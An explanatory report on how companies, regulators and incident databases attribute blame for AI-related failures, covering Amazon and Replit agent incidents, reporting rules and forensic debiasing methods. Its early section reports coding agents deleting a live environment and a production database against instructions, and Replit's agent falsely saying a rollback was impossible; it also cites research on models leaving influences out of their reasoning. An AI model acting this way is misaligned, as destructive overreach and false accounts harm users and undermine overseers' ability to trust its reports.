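In December 2025 an Amazon service that shows cloud customers their spending failed for 13 hours in mainland China. Two months later the Financial Times, citing four people familiar with the matter, reported that engineers had let Amazon's coding agent Kiro make changes without a second person's approval. The agent had chosen to "delete and recreate the environment". Amazon had written an internal post-mortem but has not published it.

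Amazon publicly replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". The engineer's account had wider permissions than intended, and Amazon argued that the same thing could have happened with any tool or by hand. It did not dispute that Kiro had deleted the environment.

The permissions were clearly a cause, since the agent could not have deleted anything without them, but that doesn't rule out the agent as another cause. Even if any tool could cause such an outage, some may be more likely to than others. As with Maven at Minab, finding out would require comparing error rates with and without the software. Amazon told the Financial Times that it had seen no evidence of more mistakes with AI tools, but gave no figures. It could replay the task in a test environment to investigate how likely the agent is to cause such an outage.

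The newspaper's sources also described a second outage involving an AI tool. Amazon called the claim that it had affected Amazon Web Services (AWS), its cloud business, "entirely false". A spokesperson later told GeekWire that the incident had happened elsewhere in Amazon. Amazon was therefore denying only that the outage had affected AWS, but many readers would have taken it to mean that there had been no outage.

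A similar dispute followed in March, after Amazon's shopping site had four serious failures in a week. An internal document prepared for a meeting about them had listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a longer series of incidents. The Financial Times saw both versions of the document and reported that someone deleted the reference before the meeting, as relayed in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026). This is a rare record of an organisation changing an attribution just before a review. It doesn't show whether the people at the meeting discussed AI anyway, or why the reference was deleted, which could have been out of embarrassment or to correct a mistake.

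Amazon replied that none of the incidents involved code written by AI and that only one involved AI tools. In that incident, an engineer followed bad advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon nevertheless wrote that "the cause was unrelated to AI". That is hard to accept, because the AI tool seems to have contributed, along with the outdated wiki, the engineer who trusted the tool and the weak limits on what one mistake could affect.

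Corey Quinn, a consultant who helps companies reduce their AWS bills, writes in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)* (2026) that Amazon usually handles outages well and without fuss, but published two rebuttals in three weeks once newspapers mentioned AI. He accuses Amazon of sacrificing its engineers' reputations to protect a product. Amazon has a motive, since it sells Kiro. It also had a legitimate reason to respond because, by Amazon's account, the Financial Times had corrected some of its own claims about the March outages.

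The repair was finished in December, so public statements in February could not have delayed it. Amazon's new safeguards include mandatory peer review before anyone gets access to live systems, which would help whether the main problem was the permissions or the agent. In a blameless review, investigators would have started with the "user error" and looked for what caused it.

### When an AI agent explains its own failure

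In July 2025 the investor Jason Lemkin was building an app with Replit's coding agent. The agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives, although he had told it to make no further changes. When he asked about recovering the data, the agent said a rollback was impossible. Lemkin tried one anyway, and it worked. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said the company would automatically separate test databases from live ones.

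This false statement could have done more to prevent a repair than any of the companies' explanations. If Lemkin had believed it, he might have started rebuilding the records by hand. The agent also produced a confession that it had "panicked", but this text is not evidence of panic. A language model asked to explain a mistake generates a plausible explanation, and it may have no record of what led to the action.

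Even the reasoning a model writes before it answers can leave out what influenced the answer. In Anthropic research quoted in the discussion below Cherny's reply, experimenters gave models hints and confirmed that the hints affected their answers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39%. Both models date from early 2025, so newer ones may differ.

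An agent's account can still be a useful lead. When people asked Grok about South Africa in May, it sometimes replied that it had been instructed to accept "white genocide" as real. That was broadly consistent with xAI's later explanation, and Grok may have had the instructions in the text it was processing. But it could also have made up something similar from the questions people were asking. Finding out required looking at the instructions, just as finding out whether Lemkin's data was gone required trying to restore it.

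A model's analysis of records of its own behaviour can also be wrong. Cherny warned that Claude, if asked to analyse saved Claude Code sessions, might wrongly report that no reasoning had taken place, because the files no longer displayed it.

### The case for speaking early

Users often need to act before anyone knows the cause. Cherny's replies gave them settings to change, some of which helped. Early notices can also prompt users to send evidence, and Anthropic credited users' detailed reports with helping it find the bugs in both 2025 and 2026. Staying silent can also draw criticism. Dave Kennedy, who runs the security company TrustedSec, told Fortune he was glad Anthropic was addressing the problem but that "a month to get this out is crummy".

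A company under pressure may choose the cause that suits it. Amazon blamed permissions rather than its product, and xAI blamed an unnamed individual. But a convenient explanation can still be true, and not every early account was convenient. OpenAI blamed its own training choices within days, and misleading symptoms seem enough to explain Cloudflare's mistaken theory.

A company can give users much of what they need before it knows the cause of a failure, by describing the symptoms, saying who is affected and suggesting a workaround. If Anthropic had written "try high effort, and tell us if the problem continues", that would have helped users as much as Cherny's explanation did, and given those whose sessions were still losing their reasoning a clearer reason to report it.

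## Do reporting rules and incident databases preserve early explanations?

Companies can usually choose whether to publish a post-mortem, but regulators require them to report some serious failures within days. Researchers also study AI failures using public databases that collect news stories about them. Both rules and databases can preserve an early explanation, which is useful if they also keep its date and any later corrections, but harmful if the explanation stays in place after better evidence appears. The US rules for automated-driving crashes handle this best, mainly because companies must report a crash whether or not they think the automation caused it. The entries on the Minab strike in two leading databases are less reassuring.

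### What the main rules require

The table compares three sets of rules as of December 2026.

| | EU AI Act, Article 73 | California's SB 53 | US crash-reporting order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Providers of "high-risk" AI systems | Developers of the most advanced AI models | Makers and operators of cars with automated driving or driver assistance |
| Trigger | Serious harm with an established or reasonably likely link to the system | A "critical safety incident" | A crash with the automation on in the previous 30 seconds, if it meets set criteria for harm |
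| Deadline | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | 15 days; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 5 days for serious crashes; the middle of the next month for minor ones |
| Cause in the first report | The draft form asks for "likely causality" | Not required | Not required |
| Incomplete first report | Allowed | Not addressed | Allowed, with reasons for any gaps |
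| Later updates | A complete report must follow | Optional | Required for serious crashes when key facts change |
| In force | Formally since August 2026, but with little practical effect before December 2027 | Since 1 January 2026 | Since 16 June 2025, replacing earlier versions |

New York's RAISE Act resembles California's law but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, and it is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Developers will often have to file before they finish investigating, so it helps that the Act requires only a description of the incident, not an explanation.

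California's law requires an incident report to include only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model (reproduced by Counsel Stack). A developer may still have to make a claim about the cause to explain why an incident qualifies, because the law's definition includes a loss of control that causes death or injury. The deadlines for reports are 15 days and 24 hours (CalMatters, 2025), and the 24-hour reports go to law enforcement, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly.

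The reports are also exempt from California's public records law, according to the California Legislature. The exemption should keep a developer's first theory from journalists and outside investigators, but it also prevents anyone outside government from comparing that theory with the developer's later findings. By 1 January 2027, the state must start publishing annual summaries that don't identify the companies, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*.

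### Europe asks about the cause early

The current text of the European Commission's *Article 73* makes the duty to report depend partly on a judgement about cause. A provider must report immediately once it has established a causal link between its system and the harm, or a reasonable likelihood of one. If someone has died, a suspected link is enough to require a report. The deadlines in the table are the latest allowed, and they run from when the provider or the organisation using the system learns of the incident.

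The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) counts an AI system's malfunction as a cause of harm if the harm would probably not have occurred without it, even if a person made the final decision. For example, this covers a system that misreads a medical scan and leads a doctor to the wrong diagnosis. Evidence of human error therefore does not rule out the system as a cause.

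The next paragraph of the guidance partly undoes this by excluding incidents due to "unexpected errors by the system-users". A company that quickly decides the user was at fault could conclude that it has nothing to report, and the regulator would not get to review that decision. Amazon's description of its December outage as "user error" shows how readily a company can blame the user when its own tool was involved, although the EU rule would probably not have covered that outage.

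The European Commission's draft form, *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)* (2025), provides some protection against premature attribution. A company can file an initial report and later reclassify the incident as non-reportable, but it has to explain why. Initial reports must also give the expected date of the next report and say what further investigations the company plans. Companies list "possible root causes" only in the final report. But the general description, which comes before the section for the company's own analysis, is supposed to include the "likely causality". The form also has no separate place for rival explanations or the company's confidence in its own.

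A disclaimer at the end of the form states that filing it is not a conclusion that the system failed or contributed to the incident. That may reassure a company's lawyers, but it probably does less to stop an official from remembering the cause named earlier on the form. Article 73 gives authorities seven days from receiving a notification to take appropriate measures, so they may have to act long before the company's investigation ends.

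Article 73 does more to protect the evidence. If a provider's investigation would alter the system in a way that could affect later findings about the cause, the provider must tell the authorities first. Under the draft guidance, possible alterations include software updates, changes to settings, overwritten training data and edited logs. The provider does not need permission, so it can still repair a dangerous system quickly. However, this duty does not preserve records that disappear on their own, such as the text assembled for a model when it acts.

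### Has the European duty started?

Official and unofficial guides give different dates for when Article 73 takes effect. *Article 73* on artificialintelligenceact.eu lists 2 August 2026. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, lists 2 December 2027 for the uses in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products.

The confusion comes from the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July. It postponed the sections that define high-risk systems and set most of the duties for them until Latvijas Banka's two dates, but it did not postpone the chapter containing Article 73. On a literal reading, companies have had to report incidents with high-risk systems since August, but the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk do not yet apply, so it is hard to see how a regulator could enforce the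 duty before December 2027. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* does not list incident reporting among the rules that started in August.

Many high-risk systems will remain exempt even after those dates, because the Act will generally cover a system already on the market by then only if its design later changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities, however, must comply by August 2030. The European Commission was supposed to issue the guidance by August 2025 but released only a draft that September, according to its *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025).

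Since August 2025, a separate EU rule has required companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk" to report serious incidents "without undue delay". Enforcement began a year later. The Commission published a form for these reports on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*. The law firm act legal explains in *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* that the initial report does not need to include a root-cause analysis, and that companies should record missing information as missing. This is better than asking for the likely cause straight away, because a company that doesn't know the cause can say so.

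### Reporting a crash without blaming the car

NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, avoids most of these problems by basing its reporting rule on whether the automation was on. Its *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) requires a company to report a sufficiently serious crash if an automated-driving or driver-assistance system was engaged at any point between 30 seconds before the crash and the end of the crash. A crash is serious enough if it involves a death, a trip to hospital, an airbag deployment, or a collision with a pedestrian or cyclist. For automated driving, a crash also qualifies if any vehicle has to be towed away.

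A company therefore cannot avoid reporting by deciding that the driver was at fault. It also cannot wait to confirm the facts, because a news story, a customer complaint or a lawsuit is enough to start the five-day reporting period. If it lacks some information, it must send what it has and explain the gaps. NHTSA says in *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) that it wanted a broad, objective definition of a crash so that companies would make fewer subjective judgements. It rejected proposals to verify reports independently before accepting them, because it wants reports while the evidence is "still fresh".

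The order also bars companies from editing a report after they submit it. Instead, a company must file a new version by the middle of the month after it learns something materially different about any of nine items, including whether the automation was engaged and the company's narrative of the crash. Each version must be complete, so readers can compare an early account with a later one. However, companies do not have to update their monthly reports of minor crashes, and they can ask NHTSA to replace a report that contains an error, which could remove the mistaken version from view.

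Companies are most likely to suggest a cause in the narrative, and they can ask NHTSA to keep parts of it confidential. The public may then see that a company changed its account but not how.

These rules can't ensure that a company reports candidly. In two reports under an earlier version of the order, Cruise left out that its robotaxi had dragged a pedestrian. The order carries penalties of up to $27,874 a day for each violation, including untruthful reports, but NHTSA has to discover an omission before it can penalize it.

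The broad trigger can also mislead readers of the data. A car that was using driver assistance when a drunk driver hit it may appear in the same list as one whose software steered it into a barrier. NHTSA warns that the programme is not designed for comparing different companies' technology. A list of crashes that happened with the automation on becomes a premature attribution only if someone presents it as evidence that the automation caused them.

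### Short deadlines and guesses

Fast reporting helps investigators save short-lived evidence and lets regulators warn other users. Hospitals using the Therac-25 might have investigated their machines sooner if they had known about patients injured at other hospitals. But a company often can't establish the cause within days. Anthropic needed more than a week to find one bug in Claude Code after it began looking, and Article 73 would give a company only two days to report an infrastructure failure.

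NHTSA's first order, in 2021, required companies to report the most serious crashes within one day, to give the agency prompt notice, and again within ten days, to allow more time to gather information (NHTSA, 2021). The agency has since dropped the one-day report. Companies objected to the burden of the rules, and NHTSA now thinks a single report within five days, updated only when something changes, is a reasonable compromise.

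A required statement of cause might affect the company more than the regulator. In O'Brien's experiments, people who named a suspect early later favoured evidence against that suspect. An engineer who has to enter a likely cause on an official form may become attached to it in the same way, especially if changing it later would look like admitting that the first report was wrong. Nobody appears to have tested this by giving investigators forms with and without a field for the likely cause.

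There are also reasons to ask companies for a cause early. A regulator needs some idea of the cause to decide whether other users are in danger, and a company may be more careful on an official form than in public, as AECL was when it reported to the FDA on the Hamilton accident. Whether the question pushes a company to settle on a cause too soon probably depends on its wording. "What explanations are you investigating?" would give a regulator much of the same information as "likely causality" without asking the company to choose one explanation.

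### How two databases recorded Minab

Most AI failures fall outside these reporting rules, so researchers often rely on databases built from news stories. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs one that uses software to collect and classify news articles. Another is the AI Incident Database, where human editors write the entries. Both include the missile strike on the school in Minab, and the OECD's database has at least two entries for it.

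| Record | What it says about AI | System named | Formal label |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD, copy of 19 March 2026 | AI "caused a fatal targeting error" | Claude | Hazard, meaning no harm has occurred |
| OECD, copy of November 2026 | AI recommendations led to civilian casualties, including at a school | Maven | Incident, meaning harm has occurred |
| AI Incident Database, copy of August 2026 | A targeting system was "reportedly implicated" | Maven and Claude | "AI" as the main cause |

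The earlier OECD entry, *AI Targeting Error Leads to Civilian Deaths in Iran*, is a clear premature attribution. Its summary attributes the error to an AI system, "reportedly Claude". The word "reportedly" casts doubt on which system it was, but not on whether AI was the cause. Eight days before the date of this copy of the entry, the New York Times had reported that officials thought AI was probably not to blame.

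The entry also contradicts itself. It lists death as the type of harm and children among those affected, but it labels the event a hazard because "no direct harm or incident has occurred". The same explanation, word for word, is attached to an article about Anthropic's lawsuit against the Pentagon. The entry groups six articles, all in Italian, and only one links Claude to the strike. The others are about Anthropic's dispute with the government, its ethics, or AI companies hiring weapons experts. The software seems to have taken the entry's summary from one article and its label from another.

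The OECD's other entry, *US Military Uses Palantir AI System in Iran War*, names Maven and says it "directly contributed" to the strike. This is closer to what people involved in the Pentagon's review later told Bloomberg, but the review is still unpublished. The OECD marks both summaries as AI-generated and says they do not represent its official views, but a reader who searches for deaths caused by AI will still find two entries that blame different systems for the same strike.

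The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1492* is worded far more carefully. Its title refers to a "purportedly AI-enabled" system, and its description says that the school "may have been mistaken for a military site", possibly because of outdated data. It says that Maven was used in the campaign's targeting, but not that Maven or Claude chose the school. Its death toll of "at least 150" is consistent with the 157 deaths that a UN mission later reported, whereas the OECD's "165–180" is not.

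Yet the same page includes a machine-generated classification, based on categories from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), that gives the main cause as "AI". One of the two news stories listed on the page, from the Guardian, has a headline saying that AI "got the blame" and that the truth is more worrying. The main-cause field would be the easiest for a researcher to count, but it does not reflect the editor's caution.

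The AI Incident Database links each entry to its revision history, so readers can check when an attribution changed. Neither OECD entry displays such a link. If the OECD corrected the claim about Claude, later readers might not know that it had ever appeared in the monitor.

### "Alleged", "known" and "potential"

The AI Incident Database puts the word "alleged" before its list of who developed a system, who used it and who was harmed. The Minab entry, for example, says that Palantir and Anthropic allegedly developed a system that harmed schoolchildren and teachers. This avoids presenting accusations as findings, but because every entry uses the same word, readers can't tell from it whether a court has established the facts or a single newspaper has suggested them.

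Another of the database's classification systems, designed by Nikiforos Pittaras and Sean McGregor, records an AI system's goals, the technology it used and the technical failures behind an incident. It makes a more useful distinction by letting annotators label each answer "known" if they are almost certain of it, or "potential" if it is a plausible inference. Pittaras and McGregor expected the goal to be clear in nearly all cases and the technical failure to be the hardest to establish.

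Suppose a newspaper reports that a company's AI assistant has leaked customers' account numbers. An annotator could list the known goal as answering employees' requests and the known technology as a language model. Hidden instructions in a document would be listed as a potential failure, alongside others such as a faulty update. This keeps several explanations open, as Chamberlin recommended. But "known" still reflects the annotator's confidence in public sources, so a company's firm but mistaken explanation could receive that label. The August copy of the Minab entry uses only the MIT categories, so it does not separate known failures from potential ones.

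### From a news story to a statistic

The OECD entry discussed earlier shows how a claim can become more definite as it spreads. An article by D. Belli and P. Nemitz about "red lines" for AI linked Claude to a fatal targeting error. The monitor's software turned this into a short summary in which AI caused the error. There is no public evidence that anyone has used the entry in further research, but a researcher could build a dataset from the summaries and record the strike as a row with "Claude" in one column and a number of deaths in another. A later study could then include those deaths in a total caused by AI, without mentioning the article's argument or the officials' doubts.

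The MIT classification could lose its meaning in a similar way. Its heading refers to the entity that "is presented as" the main cause, so the entries describe how the sources portray an event. If someone downloads the data and shortens the heading to "cause", a description of news coverage would read as a finding about AI. A researcher who checks the result against the OECD's monitor might take agreement as confirmation, although both databases may have relied on the same early coverage. This is the same problem as a bias cascade in a forensic laboratory.

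Uncorrected entries can distort a count. Suppose, using invented figures, that a database initially lists AI as the main cause of 200 incidents, and later inquiries show that this was wrong in 60 of them. If editors correct only 12, a researcher will count 188 incidents caused by AI, and 48 of those, about a quarter, will be wrong. The researcher can't estimate the error without knowing how many entries the editors have missed.

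No study appears to have measured how often either database corrects a recorded cause after new evidence emerges, or how often independent coders agree on the cause when they read the same coverage of an incident like Minab. Agreement may well be low. The experts who labelled AI agents' failures for Zhang and colleagues were unsure about many of their answers, even with the complete logs.

The closest figures to a correction rate come from NHTSA, which estimates that companies may need to update 9% of their five-day reports on driver-assistance crashes (about 333 a year) and 4% of those on automated-driving crashes (about 112 a year). The agency attributes the lower rate to the better sensors and records in automated cars. But these are estimates of how often companies will have new information, not how often their first account was wrong, and they leave out errors that nobody notices or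 reports.

NHTSA has said publicly that companies sometimes reported driver assistance as automated driving, or the reverse, under earlier versions of the order. It says it is working with them to correct this, and its charts now use the latest version of each report. A researcher who downloaded the data before a correction would still have the old label and would have to download the data again to see the change.

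## Which safeguards against early framing have been tested?

If a regulator keeps every version of a company's report, readers can see when the account changed, but the first account can still influence investigators. Forensic scientists and intelligence agencies have developed other safeguards against this. The best evidence supports the two simplest, which are keeping irrelevant information from examiners and withholding the first examiner's conclusion from the person who checks it. There is less evidence for controlling the order in which examiners receive information, scoring the evidence against several explanations, or training people about bias. Very few studies have tested whether any of these safeguards makes conclusions more accurate.

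| Safeguard | Less bias | Greater accuracy | Better records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging the raw evidence first | No benefit from the order alone in two studies | Not shown | Yes |
| A case manager who withholds irrelevant information | Yes, but the evidence is indirect | Not shown | Only if the manager logs what was withheld |
| Blind verification | Yes, checkers disagree more often | Not shown | Yes, two separate conclusions |
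| Scoring evidence against every explanation | Only among people without analysis experience | Better on one problem, not on another | Yes, a score for each item |
| Training | Yes, when retested the same day | Not shown | No |

### Judging the raw evidence first

In 2008 Krane and colleagues proposed a procedure for DNA analysis called sequential unmasking. An examiner documents the sample from the crime scene before seeing the suspect's, and can revise that first analysis later, provided the changes are documented. Dror, Thompson and colleagues (2015), in *Context Management Toolbox*, thought this allowed too much freedom. A documented change may still come from bias, they pointed out, and the record "only makes that possibility more transparent". Their stricter version, linear sequential unmasking (LSU), limits the changes. Dror and Kukucka extended it in 2021 to work that does not involve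 comparing two samples, such as pathology and digital forensics. An examiner who follows this expanded form, LSU-E, works in four steps:

1. Examine the raw evidence alone.
2. Record a judgement and how confident you are in it.
3. Receive other relevant information piece by piece, starting with whatever is least biasing, most objective and most relevant.
4. Document every change to the first judgement and the reason for it.

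Biasing power is how strongly a piece of information pushes an examiner towards one conclusion. Information is objective if different people would interpret it the same way, and relevant if the examiner needs it for the task.

The confidence rating helps others decide how to treat a later change to the judgement. An examiner who called a judgement tentative can easily justify revising it. If the examiner was certain and then changed the judgement after seeing the suspect's fingerprint, the laboratory could ask a second examiner to review the case blind, or forbid the change. Dror and colleagues also suggest simpler limits, such as capping the number of changes or letting examiners add to their first analysis but not delete from it.

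Recording an early judgement can make people attached to it, as happened to O'Brien's participants after they named a suspect. *Evaluating the validity of testimony* (Otgaar, De Beuf and colleagues, 2024) cites a similar experiment in which mock jurors who gave a tentative verdict tended to stick to it. An examiner's first judgement could also become a premature attribution, though it would at least be based on the evidence rather than on claims made at a press conference.

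### A worksheet for deciding what comes first

*A practical tool for information management in forensic decisions* (Quigley-McBride, Dror and colleagues, 2022) provides a worksheet to help laboratories apply LSU-E. The user names a piece of information and its source, rates it from 1 to 5 on each of the three criteria, explains the ratings, and describes how to limit any harm. High scores mean the examiner should see the information late or never. The table shows some of the suggested ratings, with objectivity and relevance reversed so that a high score is always bad.

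| Information | Biasing power | Subjectivity | Irrelevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sample from the crime scene | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| The suspect's sample | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Rankings from a fingerprint database | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Another examiner's conclusion | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| The suspect's confession | 5 | 3 | 5 |

Quigley-McBride and colleagues apply the worksheet to the FBI's mistaken fingerprint match in the Mayfield case. The examiner would first analyse the Madrid print alone. A colleague would run the database search and shuffle the candidates, so that the examiner could compare them without knowing how the software had ranked them. The examiner would see the rankings only after reaching a conclusion, and would have to justify any change to it.

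The ratings are judgements based on published experiments, and they may not carry over to new kinds of work. A confession is rated highest for biasing power, but it had little effect on the digital examiners in Sunde and Dror's experiment.

Experts also disagree about the best order. Otgaar and colleagues asked 52 legal psychologists how they would assess a child's allegation of abuse using a video of the police interview, its transcript and the suspect's statement. Sixteen chose the order the researchers thought LSU-E implied, with the video first, the transcript second and the suspect's statement last. Nineteen preferred to read the transcript before watching the video. Some psychologists considered the video the most accurate evidence, while others worried that the child's visible emotions would sway them. Two people could therefore both follow LSU-E carefully and see the evidence in different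 orders.

Quigley-McBride and colleagues write that a growing number of laboratories use LSU, but they could cite only a few first-hand accounts, in fields such as firearms, bloodstains and forensic entomology. These accounts describe how to implement the procedure but don't provide evidence that laboratories made fewer mistakes after adopting it. No laboratory appears to have published before-and-after error rates for LSU-E.

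### Does the order make a difference?

In *Bias is persistent*, Oberlader and Verschuere (2025) tested the central idea of LSU-E on 308 people, most of whom had never assessed an offender. Participants used a standard scoring tool to estimate how likely a fictitious man convicted of rape was to reoffend. The researchers told them the correct score, and participants then decided how closely to follow it in their final assessment. One group received only the information the tool required. A second group also read irrelevant details about the case before using the tool, and a third read the same details after using the tool but before making the final assessment.

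The irrelevant details moved people's assessments away from the score, and reading them later did not reduce the bias. The results were about 23 times as likely if the details biased people as if they did not, and about six times as likely if the order made no difference as if sequencing reduced the bias. Moving away from the score probably made the assessments worse, since scoring tools generally predict reoffending better than unaided judgement, but the man was fictional, so there was no real outcome to compare them with.

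Kukucka and Quigley-McBride objected that the experiment did not test LSU-E fairly, because LSU-E would exclude irrelevant information instead of delaying it. They also pointed out that real examiners do not learn the correct score halfway through. Oberlader and Verschuere (2025) replied in *Challenges and future directions in studying sequencing as a debiasing strategy* that psychologists who assess offenders often have little guidance on what counts as relevant, so they probably do use irrelevant material. They accepted that the experiment left out other parts of LSU-E, such as documenting each change, and that it should be repeated with experts.

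*Contextual information in medicolegal death investigation decision-making* found a similar limit when it tested how people classify deaths from a single gunshot wound. Participants relied more on the circumstances than on the autopsy, whichever they received first, and some changed conclusions they had initially based on the autopsy. This may have been sensible, because a wound alone may not show whether a death was suicide or homicide. The researchers suggest that the order of information matters little when the physical evidence is either very weak or very clear.

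Both results suggest that recording a first judgement does not protect the final one. CSAFE's *A Practical Tool for Information Management in Forensic Decisions* (2025), a summary from the US research centre that funded the worksheet, describes LSU-E as "still effective when used at any point in the analyst's workflow". The evidence doesn't support that as a claim about bias. But the record does let a reader see how far the judgement moved and what the examiner learned in between.

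### Case managers

Oberlader and Verschuere's experiment supports a different remedy, withholding irrelevant details, because the people who never saw them stayed closest to the score. In a laboratory, a case manager can do this by reading the whole file, talking to the police, and deciding what each examiner sees and when. Dror cites research in which fingerprint experts were exposed to a suspect's criminal history more than 40% of the time, although it is of no use in comparing two prints.

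Someone still has to combine the evidence. Dror, Morgan and colleagues (2017), in *The Bias Snowball and the Bias Cascade Effects*, assign that job to people such as the detective, the jury or the case manager. The aim is to keep each examiner's result independent until the evidence is combined, so that nobody counts the same evidence twice.

The evidence for case managers is indirect, because the experiment tested the effect of missing information, not how well a manager chooses what to withhold. A manager who already believes the official explanation may judge evidence against it irrelevant and withhold it. The worksheet offers some protection if the manager uses it to list everything withheld and why, because someone else can then review those decisions.

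### Blind verification

In blind verification, a second examiner analyses the same evidence without knowing the first examiner's conclusion. Many laboratories instead tell the second examiner what the first concluded. *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence* describes an examiner who wrongly declared a match in a proficiency test and explained that a colleague had verified the result "independently, but not blinded". The colleague had agreed without any discussion.

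The same paper describes the only study of how verification affects firearms examinations. The study used real cases from a European country. The odds that the second examiner, the verifier, would disagree with the first were five times as high when the verifier did not know the first examiner's conclusion. If verifiers who knew the conclusion disagreed in 2% of cases, those who did not would disagree in about 9%. Knowing the conclusion had more effect when the first examiner had higher professional status than the verifier, which suggests that some verifiers were deferring to a senior colleague.

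This is good evidence that blind verifiers are more independent, but not that they are right more often, because there is usually no way to check in real cases. Some of the extra disagreement probably comes from inconsistency between judgements rather than from correcting bias. Quigley-McBride and colleagues cite a study in which fingerprint experts who examined the same prints twice reached a different conclusion 10% of the time. Even so, an organisation is better off knowing when two competent people read the evidence differently.

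*Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* reports that in eight of the first 40 blind firearms verifications at the Houston Forensic Science Center, the two examiners reached different conclusions about some of the evidence. Under the laboratory's rules, examiners who disagree discuss their reasons, and a third examiner does an independent analysis if they still cannot agree. All eight pairs agreed after discussion. The result doesn't show whether they found the right answer together or one examiner gave way to the other. Keeping both original conclusions in the file would let a later reviewer look into this.

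### Scoring the evidence against every explanation

Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH) is a method for intelligence analysts that Richards Heuer set out in a 1999 book published by the CIA. The analyst makes a table with a column for each explanation and a row for each item of evidence, scores how well each item fits each explanation, then concentrates on the evidence that counts against them. The warehouse fire from Johnson and Seifert's experiments is a simple example, with invented scores from −2 (strongly against) to +2 (strongly for).

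| Evidence | Paint and gas fed the fire | An arsonist used petrol | A short circuit lit the stationery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thick, oily smoke | +2 | +2 | −1 |
| Explosions | +2 | +1 | −2 |
| The closet was empty | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| Petrol-soaked rags in the hall | 0 | +2 | 0 |

Someone who suspects paint and gas will see the smoke as evidence for that explanation, but the first row shows that smoke fits arson equally well. The empty closet is more useful because it counts against only one explanation. ACH does not specify how to combine the scores, so two analysts can fill in identical tables and still reach different conclusions.

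Cheikes, Brown and colleagues (2004), in *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses*, tested analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) at MITRE, an American research organisation. They gave 24 people sixty pieces of evidence about the 1989 gun turret explosion on the battleship USS Iowa, in four rounds of fifteen. Twelve used ACH and scored each item as they read it, while the other twelve scored the items only at the end. After each round, everyone divided 100 points among three explanations: powder bags rammed too hard, a spark from static electricity, or sabotage by a member of the crew.

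The researchers arranged the evidence so that the early rounds favoured ramming and sabotage, while the full set favoured static electricity. Analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) did not significantly reduce anchoring. Both groups gave ramming the most points at the end, an average of 36 with ACH and 43 without it. The score for static electricity rose from 23 to 32 in the ACH group and fell from 30 to 29 in the other group. With so few people, this difference could easily be due to chance.

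To measure confirmation bias, the researchers checked whether people who were more confident in an explanation then scored the next round of evidence as more favourable to it. The table gives the correlations, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

| | With ACH | Without ACH |
|---|---|---|
| Worked as intelligence analysts | 0.30 (5 people) | 0.18 (7 people) |
| No such experience | 0.19 (7 people) | 0.77 (5 people) |

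ACH made a large difference to people without professional experience and no significant difference to the analysts. The analysts may have had less to gain, because they showed less bias overall. But the result is much less certain than it looks, because the figure of 0.77 comes from only five people and the statistical test treated nine measurements from each person as independent.

People mostly showed the bias by giving too much weight to evidence that favoured their preferred explanation. They hardly ever scored evidence against it as evidence for it. When people scored evidence that the researchers considered neutral as either for or against their explanation, those who didn't use analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) counted it as support 61 times out of 78, compared with 53 out of 101 for those who did. The ACH group's errors were more evenly balanced but no less common, so a method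 can reduce bias without making people more accurate.

The Iowa experiment could not test accuracy directly, because nobody has conclusively established what caused the explosion. An earlier experiment (Folker, 1999) used two problems with known answers, and ACH helped intelligence analysts solve one but not the other. Cheikes and colleagues concluded that ACH in its existing form was not a robust remedy for confirmation bias, though they thought variations were worth testing.

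The evidence is stronger for the idea behind ACH, that people should consider several possibilities. In Miller's hair experiment, examiners made far fewer false matches when they received hairs from five suspects than from one. Quigley-McBride and colleagues attribute the benefit of such line-ups to examiners becoming more cautious about declaring a match. That caution would also make examiners miss some real matches, which Miller's experiment could not detect because it contained none.

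### Can training reduce bias?

Dror argues that knowing about bias does not prevent it, and that trying hard to suppress it can make it worse. Research on jurors supports the first claim. Oberlader and Verschuere cite a meta-analysis of 48 experiments with 8,474 participants, in which inadmissible evidence influenced verdicts even though jurors were told to ignore it.

*Debiasing training reduces confirmation bias in national risk analysts* (Heerma van Voss, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) appears to contradict this. The researchers tested 118 master's students and 71 analysts who assess dangers such as floods, terrorism and nuclear accidents for a European government. The 71 were more than half of all such analysts in the country. In about 40 minutes of training, participants heard a 15-minute lecture on bias, then worked together on a business case modelled on NASA's decision to launch the space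 shuttle Challenger. Before and after the training, they answered questions that tested whether they would look for evidence that could prove a theory wrong or only for evidence that would confirm it.

The 56 analysts and 116 students who completed both questionnaires showed less confirmation bias after the training. The effect was medium-sized by convention (a partial eta squared of 0.109) and similar in both groups. Substantial bias remained in both groups. The analysts' average scores stayed above 0.35 on a scale from 0 (no confirmation bias) to 1 (bias on every question).

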